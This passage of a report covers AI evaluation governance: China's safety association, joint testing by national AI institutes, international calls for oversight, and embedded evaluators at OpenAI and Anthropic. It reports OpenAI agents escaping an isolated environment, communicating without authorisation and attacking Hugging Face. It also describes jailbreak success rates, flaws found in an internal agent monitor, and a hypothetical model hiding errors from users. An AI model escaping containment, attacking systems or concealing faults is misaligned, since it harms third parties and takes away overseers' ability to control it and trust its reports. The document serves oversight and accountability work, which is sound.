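China also has a body that presents itself as the counterpart of the British and American institutes. The China AI Safety and Development Association made its debut in February 2025 beside the AI summit in Paris. Its English name puts safety before development, and its Chinese name reverses the order. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists eight members:

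- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology
- the China Center for Information Industry Development

None of the association's members is a commercial developer, and several sit under ministries. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) write in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that the association's main job is to represent China in talks abroad. In June 2025 they found no sign that it tested models itself, or that it had its own staff or budget. Its phone number and address were Tsinghua's. Some members do test models, both for content that officials think harms the national image and for dangers such as advice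 on making toxic chemicals. The quality of this work isn't always clear.

The association's relationship to the government is also unclear. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who announced it, said only that it had government support. Sheehan heard that it comes under the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, though it is not formally part of the government. By his account, Chinese officials had learned that they would need their own institute before they could be considered for the international network of such bodies. Agencies competed to own the new institute, and the government settled on an association of existing organisations.

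Some of the association's leading figures take catastrophic risk very seriously. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua, has warned publicly that AI could eliminate humanity if nothing is done about it. But the association gives Yao and his colleagues no power to fail a model. The CAC has that power, and its main concern has been political content. However, Tsinghua, Peking University and the Institute of Automation also helped draft the 2025 standard, and the people who worry about catastrophe may have more influence through that work than through the association.

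### A captured body and an objectionable mandate

An evaluator is captured when somebody turns it away from its public purpose. In China the state has published that purpose, which includes protecting the socialist system. A tester that fails a model for criticising the Party is therefore doing the job it was given, and a critic abroad who calls the tester captured by the government would be objecting to its mandate.

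The distinction matters because independence helps when someone is interfering with a good mandate, but a bad mandate has to be changed. The reforms that made Gujarat's auditors more accurate would make Chinese testers more accurate at finding political dissent, and a director with a fixed term would be freer to enforce a bad rule.

The changes to the British and American mandates looked more like policy than capture partly because elected governments made them in the open. China's criteria are open too, but voters can't remove the people who set them. It still seems better to keep the narrow meaning of capture, and to say separately that a mandate without democratic consent has a weaker claim to stand for the public interest. Under a broader definition, in which the Party has captured the whole state, every Chinese public body would be captured from the start, and the word could no longer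 separate an honest tester from one who took a bribe.

Capture in the narrow sense is still possible in China. A provincial office might approve a local company's model without proper scrutiny, or an official might use the political criteria to delay a competitor of a firm he favours. Either would depart from the published purpose. There is no public evidence of such a case, but outsiders would have difficulty finding one.

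### Whether politics crowds out safety

The mandate covers privacy, discrimination and harm to health as well as politics, and Western developers block much of the same material. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) tested five Chinese and five foreign models with questions based on China's content rules. The foreign models refused 89% of the plain questions and the Chinese models 80%. A tester who follows the mandate therefore does some ordinary safety work, which narrows the complaint to political priorities displacing the rest of that work.

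The criteria partly support that complaint. The 2024 document told companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help to make biological or chemical weapons, but set no questions or pass mark for these dangers. The 31 risks in the 2025 standard don't include them by name, though a tester could fit some under national security. A company that wants its registration has a clear reason to spend its engineers' time on the questions that count towards registration.

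The models' behaviour fits this pattern. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared how often Chinese models explicitly refused English requests about China and about foreign states. DeepSeek refused 90% of the requests about China and 11% of those about foreign states, and Kimi K2.6 refused 85% and 11%. The registration tests are a likely cause, but China's older censorship rules would push companies the same way. English jailbreaks overcame 75% of the Chinese models' refusals and 41% of the American models'. In the benchmark of China's content rules, however, the Chinese models held out better when a prompt added a dangerous persona and an order not to refuse. The results may depend on the kind of attack. The standard sets no separate pass mark for jailbreaks.

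None of this proves that politics displaced other safety work, because without the focus on politics the CAC and the companies might simply have done less, rather than working on weapons or cyberattacks. Sheehan reports that over the past two years or so the CAC and the bodies under it have also taken up psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents. In 2025 TC260 and CNCERT published a framework that gives considerable space to extreme risks such as the loss of human control, and TC260 is using it to plan new standards. If one of these standards set a separate question bank and pass mark for biological weapons, a good score on politics could no longer make up for a bad score on biological weapons.

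## Joint testing by national institutes, and which countries set its terms

According to Sheehan, Chinese officials wanted a safety institute partly so that an international network of these institutes would consider admitting China. The network launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It still had the same ten in July 2026. The members test models together and write guidance for private evaluators, so a method chosen by two or three members can spread to the rest and to private evaluators.

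### The network and its new name

The founding document, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), contains no procedure for admitting members and no voting rule. The members were not quite the same governments that had agreed to form the network at a summit in Seoul that May. Germany and Italy were on the Seoul list but did not become members in their own right, while Kenya joined without having been on it. Countries could join without a finished institute because the statement also covers "government mandated offices", and France and Australia set up their institutes only later.

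In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The word "safety" appears in it only in the network's old name. While the 2024 statement was about understanding risks and minimising harm, the announcement is about measuring what models can do, and about public trust as a way to get more people to use AI.

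The two aims overlap, since the 2024 statement also praised AI's benefits and good measurements are useful for both. But a body that only measures doesn't have to decide which results are bad. Britain and the United States had each dropped "safety" from the name of their own institute earlier that year. That may explain the network's choice, although the announcement doesn't identify who proposed it.

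Britain became the network's coordinator at the same time and took charge of its written guidance for 2026, but these roles did not protect its access to models. The American block on early access for the British institute ended only in October 2026, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

### Three exercises and 29 records

By October 2026 the network had published three joint exercises. In the November 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran three benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1. One tested knowledge in 14 languages, and the model did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba.

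The second exercise, in February 2025, had a cybersecurity part and a larger multilingual part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the multilingual part. Singapore's institute put 699 prompts to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts came from existing collections and covered jailbreaks, privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime. The 251 jailbreak prompts, more than a third of the total, were adapted from a set that Meta had developed. A developer had therefore supplied much of the content of a government test, although neither of the models tested was Meta's.

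The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a browser to carry out a task. Singapore led the testing on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the testing on cybersecurity. The United States did not take part.

Adan and colleagues went through the published reports and made one record for each institute in each exercise. Ten institutes in three exercises, less the American absence, gives 29 records. Each one covers five things:

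- the institute's part in the design, from leading the exercise, through adding new tasks or measures, to translating and marking answers
- whether it ran the main tests, ran tests of its own, or has no recorded runs
- whether it used the models directly or worked on results produced by another institute
- any problems with the scoring in its language
- the credit it received, such as authorship

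They also graded the evidence for each role. Seven of the 29 records are empty because the pilot's report names only the three institutes that led it, so the findings about the other members rest on two exercises.

Adan and colleagues recorded a role for Singapore and the United Kingdom in all three exercises, and for each of the others in two. The table shows the number of exercises in which each institute ran models, shaped the design or took the lead.

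| Institute | Ran models | Led or added new parts | Led the exercise or a part of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the United Kingdom | all three | all three | all three |
| Japan and the United States | one | one | one |
| Australia | two | two | none |
| France | one | two | none |
| South Korea | one | one | none |
| EU AI Office | one | none | none |
| Kenya | none | one | none |
| Canada | none | none | none |

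Adan and colleagues conclude that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. The exercise reports largely support this. In the multilingual exercise, Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot, its own open-source platform. It also wrote the guide for human markers and built the calculator that turned their marks into scores.

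Japan fits less well. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names it as a leader of the second exercise alongside Singapore and Britain, but Vij and colleagues describe it only as rerunning the Japanese-language tests, with the same settings on a slightly different computing set-up. Australia did the same for Mandarin. An institute that repeats someone else's test can catch a mistake in the result, but it hasn't decided what to test. The table lists these reruns as running models, as it does Singapore's runs in ten languages.

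Money doesn't explain the division of work very well. Canada's institute has a budget of C$50 million over five years, which is similar per year to the roughly S$10 million that Singapore's gets, yet Canada has no documented model runs in any exercise. Its staff translated or checked the Cantonese and Farsi prompts, marked the answers and wrote up both languages, much as Kenya did for Kiswahili. There was a good technical reason to let one institute run everything. If ten institutes had each used their own settings, nobody could have separated the effect of the language from the effect of the settings.

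The members that did the work also made most of the rules, and the network has no formal procedure for deciding who makes them. This does not look like capture. Nothing suggests that Singapore or Britain steered the tests towards a private aim, and somebody has to lead an exercise.

### Ten Kenyan tasks

Kenya's role grew between the second exercise and the third. In the multilingual exercise, its staff marked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the section on that language. They reported, for example, that a model might open with a warning and then give part of the harmful instructions anyway. For the agent exercise, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools for them. Among the other institutes that did not lead, only France contributed new tasks. France also ran some tests of its own, but no Kenyan runs are documented.

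*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in enough detail to follow one task through it. In an invented example, a Kenyan task tells the agent to text a customer while posing as a mobile-money company. Kenyan staff would have chosen the scenario, written the instruction, built the imitation messaging tool and translated the task into Kiswahili. This is content authority, and it would have brought in a risk that a team in London or Singapore might not have thought of.

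This part of the exercise covered two risks, one of which was fraud. Kenya could supply content for the fraud category, but there is no record of it choosing the categories or leading one. Singapore then ran the task on Moonshot with two models as agents and two others scoring their actions. The report doesn't name any of the four models.

Kenyan staff returned to mark the Kiswahili results and could consult the automated verdicts. Under the exercise's fixed rules, only an outright refusal of a malicious request counted as a pass. Doing part of the task counted as a fail, so a marker had to fail an agent that wrote a fraudulent message but never sent it, even if she thought the unsent message did no harm. She could also mark a case as impossible to assess.

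Kenyan markers made the final decision on individual Kiswahili answers, because the published pass rates used the human verdicts. Adan and colleagues' statement that the leading institute's instruments scored Kenya's tasks is therefore true only of the scoring rules. However, markers who can see a machine's verdict before giving their own may be influenced by it. The members also had some influence on the rules. In the multilingual exercise, their discussions led to a new "not applicable" category for awkward cases.

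Kenya's ten tasks also carried little weight among the exercise's 79 fraud tasks. A model that failed all ten and passed the rest would still have scored 87% on fraud. To give mobile-money fraud more weight, Kenya would have needed a say in how many tasks each source supplied, or a separate score for its own tasks.

Repeating the test later would be even harder. Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to rerun its tasks or continue the evaluation when new models came out. A Kenyan team with enough computing power could still repeat much of the multilingual exercise without permission, because anyone can download the two models' weights and Singapore put the datasets and measures on Moonshot for public use. But the agent exercise included a closed model, which a team can use only on its provider's terms.

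### Scoring that failed in some languages

In the agent exercise, the automated scorers disagreed with the human markers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scorer. On 79 fraud tasks, that would be about 12 to 32 disputed verdicts. In most risk categories, disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

India, where most speakers of Telugu and Hindi live, is not a member of the network, and Kenya had no documented part in running the tests. Adan and colleagues point out that the scoring tools therefore worked worst for the languages of people with the least control over them. They don't claim that one caused the other, and there are reasons to be cautious about inferring it. The developer of one of the two scoring models said it supported only English, so poor results in Kiswahili were to be expected. The exercise was partly meant to test how well models can judge other models,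 so the failure is one of its findings. In the multilingual exercise, the scorer disagreed with humans most often in Japanese (18.9% of cases, compared with 15% in Telugu), although Japan was one of the leaders.

A member that controlled the scoring in its own language could at least have rejected a scorer that didn't officially support that language. Adan and colleagues propose that each participant lead at least one category of harm or group of tasks, including its measures and scoring. Each would also get model access and computing power directly, on written terms lasting several years, and could publish separately. These changes would let Kenya decide what counts as fraud in a Kenyan setting, but testing would be somewhat less consistent than on a single platform.

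### How far the African projects support the argument

The study's main evidence that control of the equipment matters still comes from its twelve African projects. Those that had authority over design but lacked full control of the resources were never more than partly independent. Lelapa AI, a South African company, designed its own tests and kept ownership of its model, but it ran the tests on free computing credits that Microsoft could withdraw.

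Control doesn't have to be expensive. The South African team behind the sentiment benchmark used university hardware, some paid cloud services and volunteers. But cheap equipment doesn't guarantee control. In a Barcelona-led study of fetal ultrasound scans, hospitals in five African countries supplied images, and the whole analysis ran on one ordinary graphics card in Spain. The paper credits ten African co-authors with collecting images but lists no role for them in the design or analysis.

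The result depends on a coding choice, as well as on a definition of independence that Adan and colleagues admit is partly circular. They count a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control, because the funder can't take it back at will during the funded period, but count a company's free credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. The Hewlett Foundation funded the Ugandan speech project, one of only two rated highly independent, through a grant, so a stricter rule about grants would have left only one with that rating.

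Adan and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Two of the joint exercises also count among the twelve African projects, so the network data are not a separate check on the African pattern. All the evidence comes from documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's and may omit some roles entirely. Above all, the documents can't show whether Canada and Kenya chose their roles or had to accept them. Kenya's institute may have preferred its staff to work on writing tasks. The researchers plan to interview people who divided up the work, which could settle this.

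### Guidance with an American base

Since the agent exercise, the network has turned to written guidance. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a February 2026 post by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists eight points that the members agreed on. One is that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from place to place.

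The first full guidance document, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), followed in July. It builds mainly on NIST AI 800-2, an American text on automated evaluations, although the United States had skipped the agent exercise. It also names the British platform Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot as tools that come with many benchmarks installed. A new evaluator in Nairobi who follows the document will probably start with an American procedure and whichever benchmarks the British or Singaporean developers included. That may well be the best material available. *Best Practice* also tells evaluators to inspect test items and check automated scoring against human judgement, which should catch some of the failures seen in Kiswahili.

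The document covers automated tests, largely of what models can do. It leaves out red-teaming, most of the special problems of testing agents, and experiments on whether a model helps people do harm, such as the invented pathogen trial with forty volunteers. It also leaves out how to interpret results, although the 2024 mission statement listed shared approaches to interpretation among its aims. The network says it may cover the missing methods later, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) gives agents as the next priority. For now, members have agreed more about how to obtain a score than about which scores should cause concern.

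A wider group of countries wrote the follow-up papers. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems, France about evaluating with limited resources, and Canada about how much evaluators should disclose. Canada has therefore influenced the network's thinking on publication, even though it has no documented model runs.

### A call from nearly thirty countries

On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement on the most advanced AI. Its text, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

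1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region "have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation".
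3. Members of the United Nations should build on existing bodies and explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross certain thresholds of capability.

Reports differ on how many countries signed. According to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), the launch list had 22 leaders from 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did the president of the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the total as 21 countries and the Commission. By October, the Finnish foreign ministry put support at nearly 30 countries, Jefferson Public Radio reported.

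The first signatories included five of the testing network's ten members (Australia, Canada, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore), as well as Germany, Spain, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Moldova and the United Arab Emirates. Of the four institutes that had led a joint exercise, only Singapore's belonged to one of these signatories. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were absent, and that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds.

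The second request promises smaller states access, but no power over the criteria. A government could have "trusted evaluation" in this sense by receiving reports that the British institute wrote to its own standards. Kenya already had this kind of access in the joint exercises. The word "coordinate" could allow a larger role, but the text doesn't describe how countries would settle a disagreement about what to test.

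The institution in the third request could give them more, depending on who belongs to it and how it votes. Stubb would like something similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency within the United Nations, according to Enikos' *AI*, a Greek report drawing on Politico, but he would leave the form open so that nobody rejects the idea just because of its link to the UN. Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's presidency of the G20 would take it up. This route might be faster, but Kenya and Singapore have no seats of their own in either group, so others would draft the rules without them.

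Countries might also gain influence through the size of their markets. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, told Jefferson Public Radio that mid-sized countries could pool their economic weight with California's to get the largest developers to follow guidelines like those in the statement. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, doubts that an international framework will be easy to build before the United States has one of its own. A coalition of buyers could probably press for testing in general, but it would still need people able to write the tests if it wanted them to reflect its own risks.

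BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that a smaller group of governments (Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) signed a related pledge in November, the "Paris call", with ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, and all the signatories agreed to develop and follow common technical standards. BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA complained that the pledge lacks means of enforcement. The first signatories included more companies than governments, and no African government was among them.

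## Outside evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI, one of the companies that signed the Paris call, had paid for an outside test of AI models well before 2026. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, unpublished problems written by professional mathematicians. The best models at the time solved about 2% of them. In December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%, and Epoch revised its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support, which many of the mathematicians had not known about.

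The arrangement became widely known in January 2025, after a contractor complained online. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see most of them, along with their solutions. It had agreed not to train its models on them, but only verbally.

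There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement. But a company that holds the questions and answers can benefit without training on them, by privately running several versions of a model on the benchmark and announcing the one that scores best. Epoch admitted that it should have pressed harder for the right to tell its contributors, and promised that in future it would tell them about funding and data access from the start. It also prepared a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Withholding the solutions makes the score more trustworthy, but Epoch can keep its promise to contributors only if the next funder's contract allows it.

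### From the Hugging Face attack to the September pledges

Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment, found an unauthorised way to communicate and spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, examine its internal records of the attack.

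Mother Jones reports that the team of three initially had two days on site and came back twice, for a total of six days. That gave them at most eighteen person-days at the company. They had too much material to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' work often missed key details or was overconfident.

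METR and Redwood also sent one researcher each to a separate pilot at OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August, to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents. They could see code and documents and speak to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that they had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers had no right to disclose those redactions independently.

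On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. His first step was to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a developer and use its internal systems. Sam Altman, his counterpart at OpenAI, promised that his company would do the same and give the evaluators "employee-like access".

This went well beyond the usual arrangement. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how the company had let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. But Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. An embedded evaluator can examine how a company trains a model and uses it internally, long before release.

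On 29 September six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) each promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. A company could keep this promise by hiring one firm to answer one narrow question.

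OpenAI presented its November programme as support for its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It announced the programme the same week California sued the company over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme may well satisfy the Accord but falls short of Altman's pledge, which the announcement did not mention.

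### What the companies agreed

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the first level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the second see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can challenge in public. Those at the third have access similar to an employee's and much the same publication rights as those at the second.

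METR is at the third level. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, is at the first level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, is due to test models and check whether they behave as intended.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in a post called "Our first phase of embedded assessments". Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether finished models behave as intended. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside a model as it works, will help monitor training runs.

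The table compares the terms that the companies and Apollo have announced, and adds details from press reports. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. A dash means that the sources cited in this section do not give the term.

| Agreement | Payment | Length | Systems seen | Staff who may be interviewed | Redaction rights | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | None | — | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as with a colleague | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can object publicly | No approval needed |
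| Anthropic and SecureBio | — | — | Material for a review of one chapter of a risk report | — | — | Needs approval |
| Anthropic and Accenture | — | — | More limited than METR's | — | — | More limited than METR's |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | — | Four months | Selected models, checkpoints, code, training data and monitoring records | Those OpenAI approves; Apollo can propose others | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports; staff statements need attestation or independent proof |
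| OpenAI and METR | None | — | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from one large run | — | Confidential information | After redaction |
| OpenAI and Transluce | — | — | Models and safety documents that OpenAI has approved | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Confidential information | After redaction |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | — | — | Internal workings of models during training | — | Confidential information | Findings as the work progresses; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

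The two entries of "none" under payment reflect METR's own policy. According to a paraphrase by the marketing firm Stan Ventures, OpenAI's general rule for outside testers allows funding or subsidised computing but never ties payment to positive results. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but testers may still hope that such a report will win them another contract.

Under Anthropic's terms, the evaluators with the least access also have the least control over their reports. SecureBio needs approval to publish because of its level of access. The announced rule for that level isn't limited to hazardous biological details, so those details can't be the whole reason for the requirement. Anthropic has promised to consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

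Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* lists four conditions that Anthropic sets for embedded evaluation: expertise, independence, deep access and freedom to publish. Independence means holding no stake in Anthropic and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture is an awkward choice by that standard because it also does business with another part of Anthropic, getting companies to adopt Anthropic's AI tools. KPBS found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. This work may bring in little of Accenture's revenue, but Accenture's consultants would still find a harsh report on Anthropic inconvenient.

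Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work because its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal suggests some commitment to independence, but an evaluator that a developer has considered buying still has an unusual reason to impress that developer.

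### Whether OpenAI has a veto

Apollo says OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It has also promised to list questions it could not assess. Some press accounts, however, describe OpenAI's rights over Apollo's work as a veto.

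The rule for conversations with staff is stricter. Apollo can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

A hypothetical case shows how the rules might work. Apollo tests a checkpoint 200 times, and the model hides an error from its user in 30 of them. An engineer then tells Apollo that colleagues noticed this behaviour weeks earlier but continued the training run. Apollo can publish its conclusion that training seems to have encouraged concealment. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove details of the reward system as a trade secret, and could perhaps also argue that the figure of 30 in 200 reveals confidential information.

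Apollo can't repeat what the engineer said unless OpenAI confirms it or a record Apollo can see proves it. If neither happens, readers learn that OpenAI declined to attest to something, but not that staff knew about the problem and carried on, which might be the most important fact in the assessment.

OpenAI therefore has a limited veto. Under these terms, it can block some of what its employees say and much of the supporting evidence, but it can't block an adverse conclusion. How much it can block depends heavily on who decides whether a request is really about confidentiality, since almost any detail of an unreleased model is confidential. SecureBio's need for Anthropic's approval is closer to an ordinary veto, although Anthropic's programme has been better received.

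OpenAI's control over the scope of evaluations may matter more than redaction, because readers can see a redaction but will find it harder to notice that evaluators never examined a particular training run. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI can also withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, though it agreed not to hide data merely because they were unfavourable.

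METR's terms with Anthropic leave the company less room for this, but they still let it withhold its models' architecture, which it does because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Architecture can affect whether people can follow a model's reasoning, so if Anthropic adopted a design that made this reasoning unreadable, METR might need the information that the company was most reluctant to share.

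### METR's money and what it still needs from developers

METR has gone further than most evaluators to avoid payment from the companies it assesses. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, and lists the Hugging Face investigation among them. OpenAI therefore didn't pay for that report, which covered a very embarrassing event for the company.

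METR can afford this because its donors have become much more generous. It raised roughly $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026, compared with $13.6 million in 2024. The two figures may not be comparable, since donors can pay a commitment over several years. In October 2024, for example, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced that about $17 million from a single funding initiative would support its work.

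METR's donors include foundations, pooled funds, Britain's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A contract with the European AI Office supplies a small part of its income. METR now refuses donations made by employees of leading AI developers or at their direction. Its founder, Barnes, wrote earlier in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to such donations if they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers.

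METR still depends on developers for some kinds of access. It could use its donations to buy ordinary access to a public version of Claude, but it can't buy Anthropic's internal records or an unreleased model. Its home page lists 22 assessments since March 2023 and marks 19 of them as involving a company. The other three concerned models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers whose models anyone can download.

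Developers also give METR free tokens, the units in which they charge for using a model, and METR uses them for research as well as evaluations. According to a METR report quoted by KPBS, the free tokens and METR's work on unreleased models give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

Relying on donors also carries risks. METR exists to find out whether developers are likely to lose control of advanced AI, and its major donors presumably consider that danger serious. An evaluator that kept finding little to worry about might eventually struggle to raise money. This would push it towards more alarming reports, the opposite of what a developer would want. There is no evidence that donors have influenced a finding, and having many donors makes it easier to cope with losing one.

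Personal ties are another possible source of bias. Barnes used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. METR has disclosed that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts staff from some developers, and that some people involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR tries to balance the skills a project needs against possible bias. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have met during their careers. This is likely to remain true while the field is so small. Barnes has said METR is struggling to hire enough researchers, so more money won't quickly solve the problem.

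### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator needs employees who are willing to talk. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

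Balesni similarly wrote that OpenAI had told him on his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned that those who remained at OpenAI would see the dismissals as a threat, but did not describe being told what Balesni was told.

OpenAI denied that it had dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement of 9 October, reported in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. OpenAI also alleged a breach of trust that went beyond what the three researchers had described in their open letter, but declined to argue the details in public, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

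The two sides may disagree less about what happened than about whether it was allowed. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report, attributed to people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI let the three go for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. If that is right, contact with an evaluator was part of OpenAI's reason for firing them as well as part of the employees' complaint. The public can't judge whether they exceeded their permission, because OpenAI hasn't published what they shared or what the rules said. The former employees also have an interest in their own version.

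Carpenter and Moss's standard requires proof of intent, which this evidence doesn't provide. Outsiders can't tell whether a company dismissed someone for giving away its secrets, which it is entitled to do, or used a secrecy rule to remove someone who was too helpful to an investigator.

Whichever account is true, other employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong have good reason to tell outsiders as little as possible. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, quotes Balesni's second-hand claim that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones.

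Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. Instead, OpenAI signed an agreement with METR six weeks later. But according to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreement's scope would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

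### What the critics want changed

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that OpenAI's evaluators have very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also quotes her as saying that interviews "help you find your blind spots."

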